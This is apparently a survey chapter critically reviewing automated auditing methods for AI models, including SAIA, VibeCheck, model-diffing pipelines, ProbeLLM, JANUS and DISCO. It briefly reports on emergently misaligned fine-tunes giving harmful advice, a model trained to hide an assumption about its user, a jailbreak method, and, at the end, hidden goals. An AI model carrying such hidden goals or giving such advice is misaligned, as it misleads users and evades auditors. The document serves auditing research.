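Ten other models each relied on two attributes. In five of them, the score stayed high only if both attributes were present, such as a bench being both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these models. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one model. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes in any of the ten.

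Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. This can explain only one of its four failures, since their results show that it found neither attribute in the other three. The design of the experiments may be a better explanation. If a bench only has to be wooden or on a beach to score highly, replacing the wood of a beach bench with metal doesn't lower the score, and neither does moving a wooden bench to a city. Each test suggests that the attribute it removed is irrelevant. To find the rule, the agent has to remove both attributes at once, which it has little reason to try after two negative results. For one such detector, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which describes typical high-scoring pictures but misses the rule.

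Even the "either" rule is simple compared with what a trained classifier may learn. Each planted fault either lowers the score by a fixed proportion or leaves it unchanged, and each has a short name because the researchers had to describe it in text for SigLIP. A trained network may combine dozens of weak cues, some of which have no ordinary name. Good results on the benchmark therefore show that SAIA can find faults that can be described in a sentence, but they don't show how many real faults can be described that way.

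### CLIP's teachers and YOLOv8's pedestrians

Li and colleagues ran SAIA on two widely used models. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, an object detector the paper describes as trained for autonomous driving, it was the detection score. SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees. The researchers write that nobody had documented these dependencies before.

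They also checked the descriptions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table shows the average score for each group.

| Concept | Model | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
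| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference has the expected direction on real photographs, so the generated images didn't create these patterns. But the gap for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, and the gap for wine glasses nearly vanishes. It is hard to say whether differences that small mean anything without knowing the number of photographs or the spread of their scores. Both YOLOv8 gaps grow, and a score of 0.07 for a pedestrian is low enough that many systems would discard the detection.

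Reliance on an attribute is also not always a fault. A teacher outside a classroom may look like anyone else, so the classroom is reasonable evidence, and a lower similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP would choose the wrong label. Li and colleagues say that SAIA is meant to reveal dependencies, and they leave the user to judge whether each one is a fault. In the pedestrian case it clearly is, since people cross the road in other places too.

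Whether the crosswalk is responsible remains uncertain. In the poster, SAIA's description is that YOLOv8 relies on "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts". That combines a viewpoint, a pose and a setting, and the crosswalk is only part of the setting. Pedestrians photographed elsewhere may also be smaller, farther away or partly hidden behind parked cars. The real photographs don't settle the question, because comparing different pictures with and without an attribute gives the same kind of evidence as Bias-to-Text.

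An experiment could separate these explanations by editing two copies of a photograph of someone on a crosswalk, leaving the person untouched in both. In one copy, plain road is painted over the stripes. In the other, which serves as a control, an equally large patch of road without stripes is repainted. If the detector's score is 0.50 for the original, 0.30 without the stripes and 0.47 for the control, then repainting alone lowers the score by 0.03, and the loss of the stripes accounts for the other 0.17 of the drop. Repeating this on many photographs would give the average effect of crosswalks, and changing the pose while keeping the stripes would give the average effect of pose.

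### What an edit changes

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to measure which cues vision-language models depend on:

R = P(wrong answer after a misleading edit) − P(wrong answer after a matched control edit)

To test reliance on the surrounding scene, for example, the method erases an object from a photograph, leaves the things that usually appear with it, and checks whether the model still reports the object. The control is a question about an unrelated absent object, paired with the same edited image. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Editing itself therefore had a small effect in those models, but it could account for a larger share of the total when the cue is weak, as the classroom seems to be for CLIP.

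SAIA can also edit images, but it isn't required to include a control. Its final check generates 20 separate images rather than editing any. Within each set, the prompts hold only the named attribute constant while everything else varies. This variety keeps one odd image from deciding the result, but it doesn't rule out the influence of something that changes along with the attribute. If the generator draws more men whenever the prompt mentions an office, the check can't separate the effect of the office from the effect of the men.

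Better editing tools reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) alters images through the internal features of an image generator, which allows finer changes than a written instruction. The paper cautions that the method may wrongly label a feature as relevant or spurious when those internal features aren't cleanly separated. For example, if an edit meant to change hair colour also made a face look younger, the method would attribute the effect of age to hair colour.

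The benchmark at least has a correct answer that the agent couldn't have read beforehand. Agents tested on published findings may already know them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that Claude could recite one such result without running an experiment.

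## Describing how two language models differ: VibeCheck and its successors

MAIA and SAIA used the subject model's score for each image. A language model that writes paragraphs gives an auditor no such score, and many prompts have no single right answer. But an auditor can give the same prompts to a second model, or to an earlier version of the same one, and describe how the answers differ. D3 and D5 also compared two collections of text, but here the texts are paired by prompt.

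Someone still has to judge whether each described difference is a failure, because more humour may be a fault in a legal assistant but an advantage in a chatbot. Comparing models is most useful after a developer has changed one, because the developer knows what was supposed to change and wants to find out what else did.

### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "vibe" for an axis along which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes axes. The system keeps the ones that come up most often. Two cheaper language models then judge new pairs of answers on each axis. They give 1 if model A is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if there is no difference or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as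 0.

The average verdict is the axis's separability score. VibeCheck drops an axis if this score is within 0.05 of zero, or if the two judges agree only a little more often than chance. It then fits a simple classifier that uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o reads the pairs the classifier got wrong and looks for axes that would separate them. A second classifier predicts which answer people preferred, but VibeCheck doesn't drop axes for failing to predict preference. The researchers assume that the axes matter to users because the prompt asked for informative ones.

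VibeCheck tested its system on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Llama 3 70B was friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. With ten axes, the system identified the model in 80% of held-out pairs, compared with 72% for ten generic axes that GPT-4o wrote as a baseline. Both sets of axes predicted people's preferences about 61% of the time.

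Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with an earlier project in which 200 people described how GPT-3.5's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts and interprets questions too literally. The researchers attribute these misses to the proposer, which is itself a GPT model and may share these weaknesses. Invented facts are also hard to notice from the text alone because they read like real ones.

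*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) describes how pairs of small classifiers differ, and grades each description by how well a language model can use it to predict one classifier's outputs from the other's. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for words in particular contexts, such as "were" in "if you were", that one language model predicts better than another.

### Frequency and accuracy

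*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of writing such descriptions. Both need only the models' answers, so they work on models available only through an online service. The researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to generate descriptions and another 500 to test them.

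The first pipeline resembles VibeCheck. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, and the system groups similar differences into clusters. It hides the models' names during clustering so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. Gemini then summarises each cluster in one description. The system attributes the description to the model that showed the trait in most of the cluster's differences, and drops the cluster if that share is below 65%.

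The second pipeline adapts the method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes both models' answers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks Llama's activations down into recognisable features, such as table syntax. The pipeline selects the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini describes them.

To test a description, an LLM judge reads each held-out pair of answers and decides which one fits it better, or that neither does. The judge doesn't know which model the description is supposed to fit. Kempf and colleagues compute two numbers from its verdicts:

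- frequency, f: the share of all prompts for which the judge picks one of the models
- accuracy, a: the share of those picks that match the description

Earlier work combined the two by subtracting the share of wrong picks from the share of right ones:

difference score = f × a − f × (1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

Very different descriptions can get the same score. A description with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100% scores 0.034 × 1 = 0.034, and one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 51.7% scores 1 × 0.034 = 0.034. On 500 prompts, the first description leads to 17 picks, all of them right. This would happen by chance about once in 131,000 tries, so the description captures a rare but reliable difference. The second leads to 500 picks, of which about 258 are right. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so the second description may not capture any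 difference.

VibeCheck's separability score is the same quantity, since it averages verdicts of 1, 0 and −1. Its threshold of 0.05 would reject both descriptions.

### A fault found and a fault missed

The figures of 3.4% and 100% come from a real description. Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly on subjects the training data didn't cover. The table shows shortened versions of some of the descriptions of the fine-tuned copy.

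| Pipeline | Description | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Language model | Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.16 |
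| Sparse autoencoder | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | 9.0% | 91.1% | 0.07 |

Both pipelines found the planted failure. The sparse autoencoder's description of it has five times the frequency, mainly because it also covers advice that goes against common practice. Frequency therefore depends on the wording as well as the model. An engineer who ranked these descriptions by difference score would read about short answers first and dangerous advice last.

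The fine-tuned copy's answers averaged 68 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 496 for the original, but only the language-model pipeline reported this difference.

Both pipelines missed the fault in another model, a version of Gemma 2 9B from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). This model answers as if the user is a woman but never states this. The pipelines reported that it gave shorter and more repetitive answers than the original model. Those differences were real but were side effects of the fine-tuning.

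Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model did have the fault, since it assumed the user was a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit this assumption. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. They then searched almost 20,000 WildChat prompts for the 513 most suitable and still found no difference for a proposer to describe.

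The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

Prompts like the wedding question might have exposed the fault, but the researchers did not run the pipelines on such prompts. An auditor would also have to suspect a gender assumption before writing them, whereas these methods are meant to find faults nobody suspects. Access to the model's internals might help. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that averages the difference between two models' internal activity on a reference text, then uses that average to steer the model's writing so that the learned behaviour appears.

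### A new version of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Neither had a planted fault, and the differences the pipelines found were undocumented. The language-model pipeline reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The sparse autoencoder pipeline reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. A simple count confirmed both reports, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical notation also rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

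The two table descriptions were over 95% accurate, but most descriptions were less accurate, and the average was 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the sparse autoencoder. Both methods averaged over 87% on the models with planted faults. Real revisions may differ in subtler ways than models altered for a test. The findings were also rather dull. Three language models rated how interesting each description would be to a practitioner if it were true, and both table descriptions got 1 out of 5.

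### Blind tests before and after a change

Kempf and colleagues report accuracy on held-out prompts but don't correct for the number of descriptions tested. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. It compares a model before and after an intervention, such as fine-tuning or an edit to its stored facts.

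The system groups prompts on similar subjects and collects both models' answers. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one description of how the models differ. The verifier, a cheaper model called Qwen3-Next-80B, then gets the description and a single answer to a held-out prompt from the same group, without the name of the model that wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The AUC of these scores measures how well the description separates the two models.

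The researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the false discovery rate at 5% or less. It ranks the M p-values, one per description, from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (rank / M). It then accepts the description with that p-value and every description with a smaller one. If only one of 135 descriptions is real, its p-value has to be below about 0.0004 for the procedure to accept it. Writing and testing a description costs about nine cents.

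### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues first tested the system on known differences. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They used 36 personas and ran each four times. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. The statements were grouped by persona, and for each persona tested, they scored only the descriptions that came from the 35 groups about other personas.

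On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions in a run passed the blind test, and an LLM judge decided that 65% of the descriptions named the planted persona. At least one did so in every run, but that is easy with 35 attempts, so the 65% is more informative. The rate ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, a view the model seldom expressed even when instructed to. The judge agreed with two human raters 77% and 83% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

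Roughly a third of the descriptions therefore passed without naming the persona. Their average AUC was still 0.90, versus 0.96 for those that named it. In one published example, the ordinary model outputs a disclaimer that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions, while the altered model quotes Hindu scripture. A description that mentioned only the missing disclaimer could separate the models almost perfectly without indicating any connection to Hinduism.

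### Distillation, editing and unlearning

The three real interventions changed the models by very different amounts. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements about values and personality, BOLD contains openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
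|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

In the distillation case, DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by its larger model, R1. The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on topic. It also described itself as an AI with no goals of its own and rejected harmful statements more consistently, whereas the original sometimes told stories about itself as a human or endorsed deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of R1's training on human feedback carried over along with its reasoning. But the original had no training as an assistant, so learning to answer questions from almost any well-behaved model might have had a similar effect.

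In the knowledge-editing case, the researchers used ROME, a method that changes individual facts by altering a model's weights, to make ten edits to Llama 3 8B. One edit changed the city where the theatre director Abel Seyler died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. The edits worked, but the model also began to mention Albania, Belarus and the USSR on unrelated prompts. When asked to complete sentences about film and television actors, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.88 on such prompts.

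The link to the edited facts is plausible, although none of the ten edits mentions Belarus. A direct test would be to make ten edits about, say, South America and check whether the drift moves there.

The edited model also answered personality questions with rating scales and psychiatric diagnoses, and it more often justified harm or deception. A standard test that measures only the probability of answering "yes" or "no" to the Persona statements barely detected these changes, showing an average shift of about 1.5 percentage points.

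The third intervention was an attempt by other researchers to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. GPT-5 still wrote 135 descriptions of how the two models differed on the Persona prompts. According to one, the original was more utilitarian than the altered model. None of the 135 passed in any of the three runs, even though this comparison had the most sensitive test, with 400 judgements per description compared with 120 for distillation. This is good evidence that the verifier filters out spurious differences that the proposer generates.

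On BOLD, about ten of the 50 descriptions passed. They were mostly about the altered model leaving sentences unfinished, giving vague answers or getting facts wrong. None mentioned Harry Potter, so the damage had apparently spread beyond the facts the model was supposed to forget. Testing only the Persona prompts would have revealed no side effects from the unlearning.

The effect was weak, with an average AUC of 0.59, and detecting it depended on the choice of verifier. When Pope and colleagues repeated the tests with other verifiers, the total for unlearning across all three prompt sets fell from ten descriptions to one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two with GPT-5 nano. For knowledge editing, the totals fell by about half.

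### What "validated" means

A description can pass the blind test by helping the verifier tell two models apart, even if some of its statements are false. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method encourages long descriptions because each extra clue may help the verifier.

One description from the unlearning comparison, about musicians, passed validation with an AUC of 0.57. It links the original model to Guitar Hero and Western music, and the altered model to legal gossip, K-pop and an offensive quotation. It is hard to see why unlearning Harry Potter would make a model mention K-pop more, so GPT-5 was probably describing details of the 20 answers it happened to read from each model.

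A description can pass even if some of its claims are false. Suppose it claims that the altered model leaves blanks, writes about K-pop and quotes threats. In the held-out answers, blanks appear in 20% of the altered model's answers and 2% of the original's, while K-pop and quoted threats never appear. A verifier that relies on blanks and gives every other answer the same score will have an AUC of (1 + 0.20 − 0.02)/2 = 0.59. The two false claims do not lower the AUC, because no answer contradicts them. The 5% limit on false discoveries applies to whole descriptions, so it does not limit how many individual claims are false.

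The system also produces a summary of themes, which separates the bundled claims and is much easier to read. But GPT-5 writes this summary after testing, and the verifier never checks it. The pipelines that Kempf and colleagues compared are less prone to bundling claims when each description comes from a single cluster of similar differences. Their sparse autoencoder still bundled some claims. For example, one description combined greater use of pronouns with a preference for aggressive business strategies.

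An auditor could split each description into single claims and test them separately. The auditor could also test decoys. If replacing "K-pop" with "country music" left the AUC unchanged, the K-pop claim contributed nothing to the score. Pope and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by shortening some descriptions by hand and testing them again. Of six shortened descriptions from the distillation comparison, four kept roughly the same AUC, so the omitted details had not helped the verifier. The other two lost more than 0.1. One of these, about narcissism, fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so some of its omitted details had helped to identify the models.

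## Mapping one language model's errors: ProbeLLM and JANUS

When questions have a single right answer, an auditor can study one language model's errors without comparing it with another model. But a list of wrong answers doesn't show what the errors have in common. ProbeLLM writes new questions, collects the ones the subject model gets wrong and describes the patterns in those errors. JANUS takes a list of possible patterns and tests whether chance could explain them.

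### Dividing a question budget

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with benchmark questions that the subject model got wrong. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, then writes new questions in one of two ways. To find new areas, a "Macro" step groups the questions so far by topic, shows GPT-5.2 a typical one from each group, and asks for a question about something else. A "Micro" step changes a detail in one earlier question, such as a name.

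The system treats the questions as a tree, in which each new question branches off an earlier one. To decide where to go next, it gives every option a score and picks the highest:

score = E/n + β √(ln N / n)

n is the number of questions an option has produced, E is how many of those the subject model got wrong, and N is the total number of questions across all options. The first term favours options that have produced many errors, and the second favours options the system has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

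Suppose the system has asked 12 questions. Ten came from Micro steps and produced six errors, and two came from Macro steps and produced one error. If β is 0.5, Micro scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and Macro scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The next question therefore comes from a Macro step, although Micro has the higher error rate. The system then uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

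### Checking answers and naming failures

The question writer must also supply a reference answer, which it can work out by running Python code or searching the web. An LLM judge, also GPT-5.2, compares the subject model's answer with the reference.

For each error, GPT-5.2 describes how the wrong answer differs from the reference answer. The system turns the question and this description into a vector, so errors can be grouped by how the model failed as well as by what the question was about. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of errors and leaves out isolated ones.

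A language model names each group after reading a few typical errors from the group's centre and others from its edge. Each edge error is paired with the most similar question that the subject model got right. These pairs indicate where the failure stops, which should make the description less likely to be too broad.

One published description concerns database design. When the subject model designed a library database, it stored each book's author in the books table, even though it had also created a separate authors table. Someone correcting an author's name would have to change it in two places.

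### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with starting questions from five benchmarks. They allowed 100 new questions per benchmark. Each question costs less than ten cents on average, so auditing a model with 500 questions costs under $50.

On these targeted questions, error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier system that writes harder questions on topics where a model has done badly. PAIR reached 35% to 46%, but its developers built it to get around models' safety training. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a reference point, since the methods have different aims. They did not test the same question writer with random choices in place of the tree search, so it is unclear how much the search contributes.

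ProbeLLM also found more groups of errors than existing benchmarks did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on benchmark questions formed two groups, averaging 114 errors each, while its errors on ProbeLLM's questions formed 11 groups, averaging 14. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a finer and more varied picture of the model's weaknesses. Some of the additional groups may come from the Micro steps, in which ProbeLLM writes several versions of one question. If the subject model gets them all wrong, those errors are likely to form a group, even if the fault doesn't extend beyond that question.

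About half of the errors found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet belonged to no group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 37%, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

### Wrong reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, the system can count a correct answer as a failure. Five people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They also agreed with the LLM judge every time, but this shows only that the judge compared answers with references accurately.

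DeepSeek V3.2 incorrectly answered 36% of the questions based on one benchmark, MMLU. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and DeepSeek's answers to those questions were right, almost a fifth of its apparent failures would be the question writer's mistakes. Such mistakes probably cluster in subjects where the question writer is weak, so they could produce a convincing but false failure description.

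The results with other question writers suggest that this may be happening. The table shows the average error rate and the number of groups.

| Subject model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes the questions | Llama 3.3 70B writes the questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41%, 9 groups | 56%, 12 groups |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31%, 6 groups | 56%, 11 groups |
| GPT-5.2 | 32%, 10 groups | 46%, 10 groups |
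| Ministral 8B | 55%, 13 groups | 61%, 14 groups |

Llama 3.3 is the weaker of these two models, but its questions produced the higher error rates. This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' claim that stronger question writers expose more severe failures. Llama may write harder questions, but it may also get more of the reference answers wrong. The paper reports no separate human check of Llama's questions.

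People compared each of ProbeLLM's failure descriptions with errors from the group it was based on. They gave the descriptions average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for being faithful, specific and useful. Unlike MultiMon, ProbeLLM does not test its descriptions by writing new questions from them.

### How JANUS tests a pattern

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduce JANUS, a method for deciding which error patterns are worth reporting. An auditor begins with a fixed set of questions, the subject model's errors on them, and a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. The auditor supplies these properties, since JANUS doesn't generate them, and must choose them before looking at the errors or base them on errors from other questions.

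For each property, JANUS computes the lift:

lift = error rate with the property − error rate without it

If a model gets 50% of long questions wrong and 30% of short ones, the lift for long questions is 20 percentage points. A negative lift means the model errs less often when the property is present.

A long list of properties will usually include some with large lifts by chance. To find out how large, JANUS makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions while leaving the errors where they are. If 30 of 80 questions were labeled long, the decoy gives that label to 30 questions chosen at random, so any lift it shows must be due to chance.

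JANUS then looks for a threshold that many real properties reach but few decoys do. For each possible threshold, it estimates what share of the selected properties are false discoveries:

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / max(1, R)

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R is the number of real properties whose lift is at least as large as the threshold, in either direction, and D is the same count for decoys.

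Suppose an auditor tests 41 properties against 100 decoys, and one property and two decoys reach a threshold of 30 points. Since 2% of the decoys passed, about 2% of the 41 properties, or 0.82, should pass by chance. One property passed, so the estimate is 0.82 / 1 = 0.82. JANUS requires an estimate of 0.10 or less, so it would reject this threshold. It chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit, which keeps the most properties.

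JANUS does all this on about half of the questions, then recomputes the lift of each surviving property on the held-out half. It confirms a property only if the lift has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

### Six patterns, then none

Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. They wrote the first set themselves. To answer each of its 160 questions, the model has to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, a single table lists each project's code. In the hard version, the model has to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. JANUS tested ten properties and confirmed six.

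| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% |
| Three lookups and an indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% |
| Three lookups, an indirect question and confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% |
| Three lookups and confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Three lookups and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% |

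The first five overlap so much that they are one finding, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge. In one published error, the model gave the vendor's code, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

Running text did not make the three-lookup questions in the fifth row harder, though the row seems to suggest it did and could mislead an engineer. The published percentages imply that the model got fewer of these questions wrong in running text (23 of 40) than in ordinary tables (29 of 40). The association JANUS confirmed is real, but JANUS found it by comparing the 40 three-lookup questions in running text with all the other questions, most of which needed only one lookup.

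The other two sets came from public benchmarks. Haiku got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 59 of 115 on a sample of LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long texts. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, but confirmed none of them.

An earlier version of the LongBench v2 audit shows what an unchecked report might have contained. In the first half of the data, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction. But this half had only 57 questions, and if a property with no effect splits them evenly, chance alone produces a gap that large almost half the time. Only one of the 20 properties, having a text dense with names and similar phrases, stood out against the decoys. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. On held-out data, the gap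 shrank to 5 points, and JANUS rejected the property.

### False reports

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that no property had any real connection with the errors. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Pope and colleagues used in their blind tests. Both methods used the same held-out check. The table shows how often each reported at least one false pattern.

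| Question set | Benjamini–Hochberg, before held-out check | JANUS, before held-out check | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed | JANUS, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worse every time, and much worse on LongBench v2. The formula explains why. If none of the 41 properties matters, their lifts and those of the 100 decoys all come from chance, so the largest lift belongs to one of the 41 about 41/141, or 29%, of the time. When it does, no decoy has a lift that high, so the estimated false share is zero and the property passes. The measured rate of 23% is a little lower, perhaps because some of the properties overlap.

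Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate of confirmed false patterns on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%. But an auditor testing yes-or-no properties doesn't need decoys, because a standard formula gives the exact probability that shuffling would produce a lift of a given size. With these probabilities and the same 10% limit, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six patterns in the linked tables and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues say the decoys showed no advantage.

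### Missed patterns

The empty results on the benchmarks are also weak evidence that Haiku's errors have no pattern. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate. They measured JANUS's power, the chance that it confirms this property.

| Audit size | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
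| Linked tables | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

Most engineers would want to know if a model got 40% of ordinary questions wrong and 55% of long ones, but an audit the size of the LongBench v2 one would miss that difference 96 times out of 100. An audit of that size is also more likely to confirm some false pattern when no real one exists (8.5%) than to confirm one real 10-point difference (1.5%), although the two figures come from different simulations.

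The small samples are probably more to blame than JANUS itself. Repantis and colleagues didn't run the power test with Benjamini–Hochberg, but a 10-point difference is hard to detect in 55 questions with any method. The LongBench v2 audit had 60 held-out questions. By their planning formula, an auditor would need about 276 to have an 80% chance of passing the held-out check alone when the difference is 15 points, assuming that half the questions have the property and the model gets 40% of the others wrong.

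JANUS requires a gap of at least 10 points on held-out data, so more data wouldn't help it find smaller differences. An auditor who cares about those has to lower the minimum in advance, which lets more false patterns through.

An unchecked audit therefore reports a lot of noise, while a strict one on a small sample misses most real failures. In principle, ProbeLLM could supply properties for JANUS to test, though neither paper tries this. An auditor could turn ProbeLLM's descriptions into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this task involve designing a database?", and apply them to a fresh set of test questions. The set would have to be fresh because ProbeLLM's search generated many of its own questions to resemble earlier failures.

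### Letting the number of tests vary

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off with language models that propose their own hypotheses about behaviour in general, not only failures. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and another was to find prompts that make an image generator favour cats of a certain colour.

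They first tried five prompting methods with no statistical check, then retested each finding with 100 new queries to see whether it was real. The estimated false discovery rate averaged between 27% and 93% on the text tasks, depending on the method, and between 51% and 67% on the image tasks. The best method on the text tasks was an agent that kept a research log and adapted its queries as it went. It averaged 7.5 findings per run, of which only about four were confirmed by the retest.

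Madras and colleagues then set aside half of each method's queries for a formal test with a 10% limit on false discoveries. This brought the false discovery rate close to or below the limit in most cases, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

Part of the loss comes from having to decide in advance how many hypotheses to allow for. The test gives each hypothesis an evidence score, which starts at 1 and grows when new answers support the hypothesis. With a 10% limit, a single strong hypothesis needs a score of at least ten times the number allowed for. If the auditor allowed for 40 hypotheses but tested only ten, the score must reach 400, whereas 100 would be enough if the auditor could count only the ten it tested.

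Counting the hypotheses afterwards normally makes the test invalid, because the results influence how many the auditor tests. The researchers' method, DISCO, avoids this by restricting the information the language model receives. In its standard form, the model choosing the next hypothesis receives only a low, medium or high rating for each earlier score, and none of the subject model's answers. DISCO then adjusts the limit to account for this small amount of information.

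On average, DISCO made 7.1 true discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar method that fixed the number of hypotheses in advance made 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was 1% or less on both kinds of task, well under the limit. It made only about one true discovery per run on the task of finding when an image generator draws accurate mirror images. Madras and colleagues suggest that language models have poor intuitions about such an unusual subject, and a statistical test can only confirm patterns that the model proposes.

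DISCO can also test the subject model on new questions whenever a hypothesis looks promising, and it drops weak hypotheses early. JANUS can only use the questions it is given. People auditing medical classifiers often have the same limitation, because they can't get more cases on demand, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest tube.

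## Searching for hidden goals: AuditBench and the question of goal misgeneralization

JANUS and DISCO look for conditions under which a subject model fails. But a model with the wrong goal behaves correctly as long as that goal and the intended one lead to the same actions, so an audit that looks for errors won't detect the wrong goal in those cases.

### A wrong goal without errors

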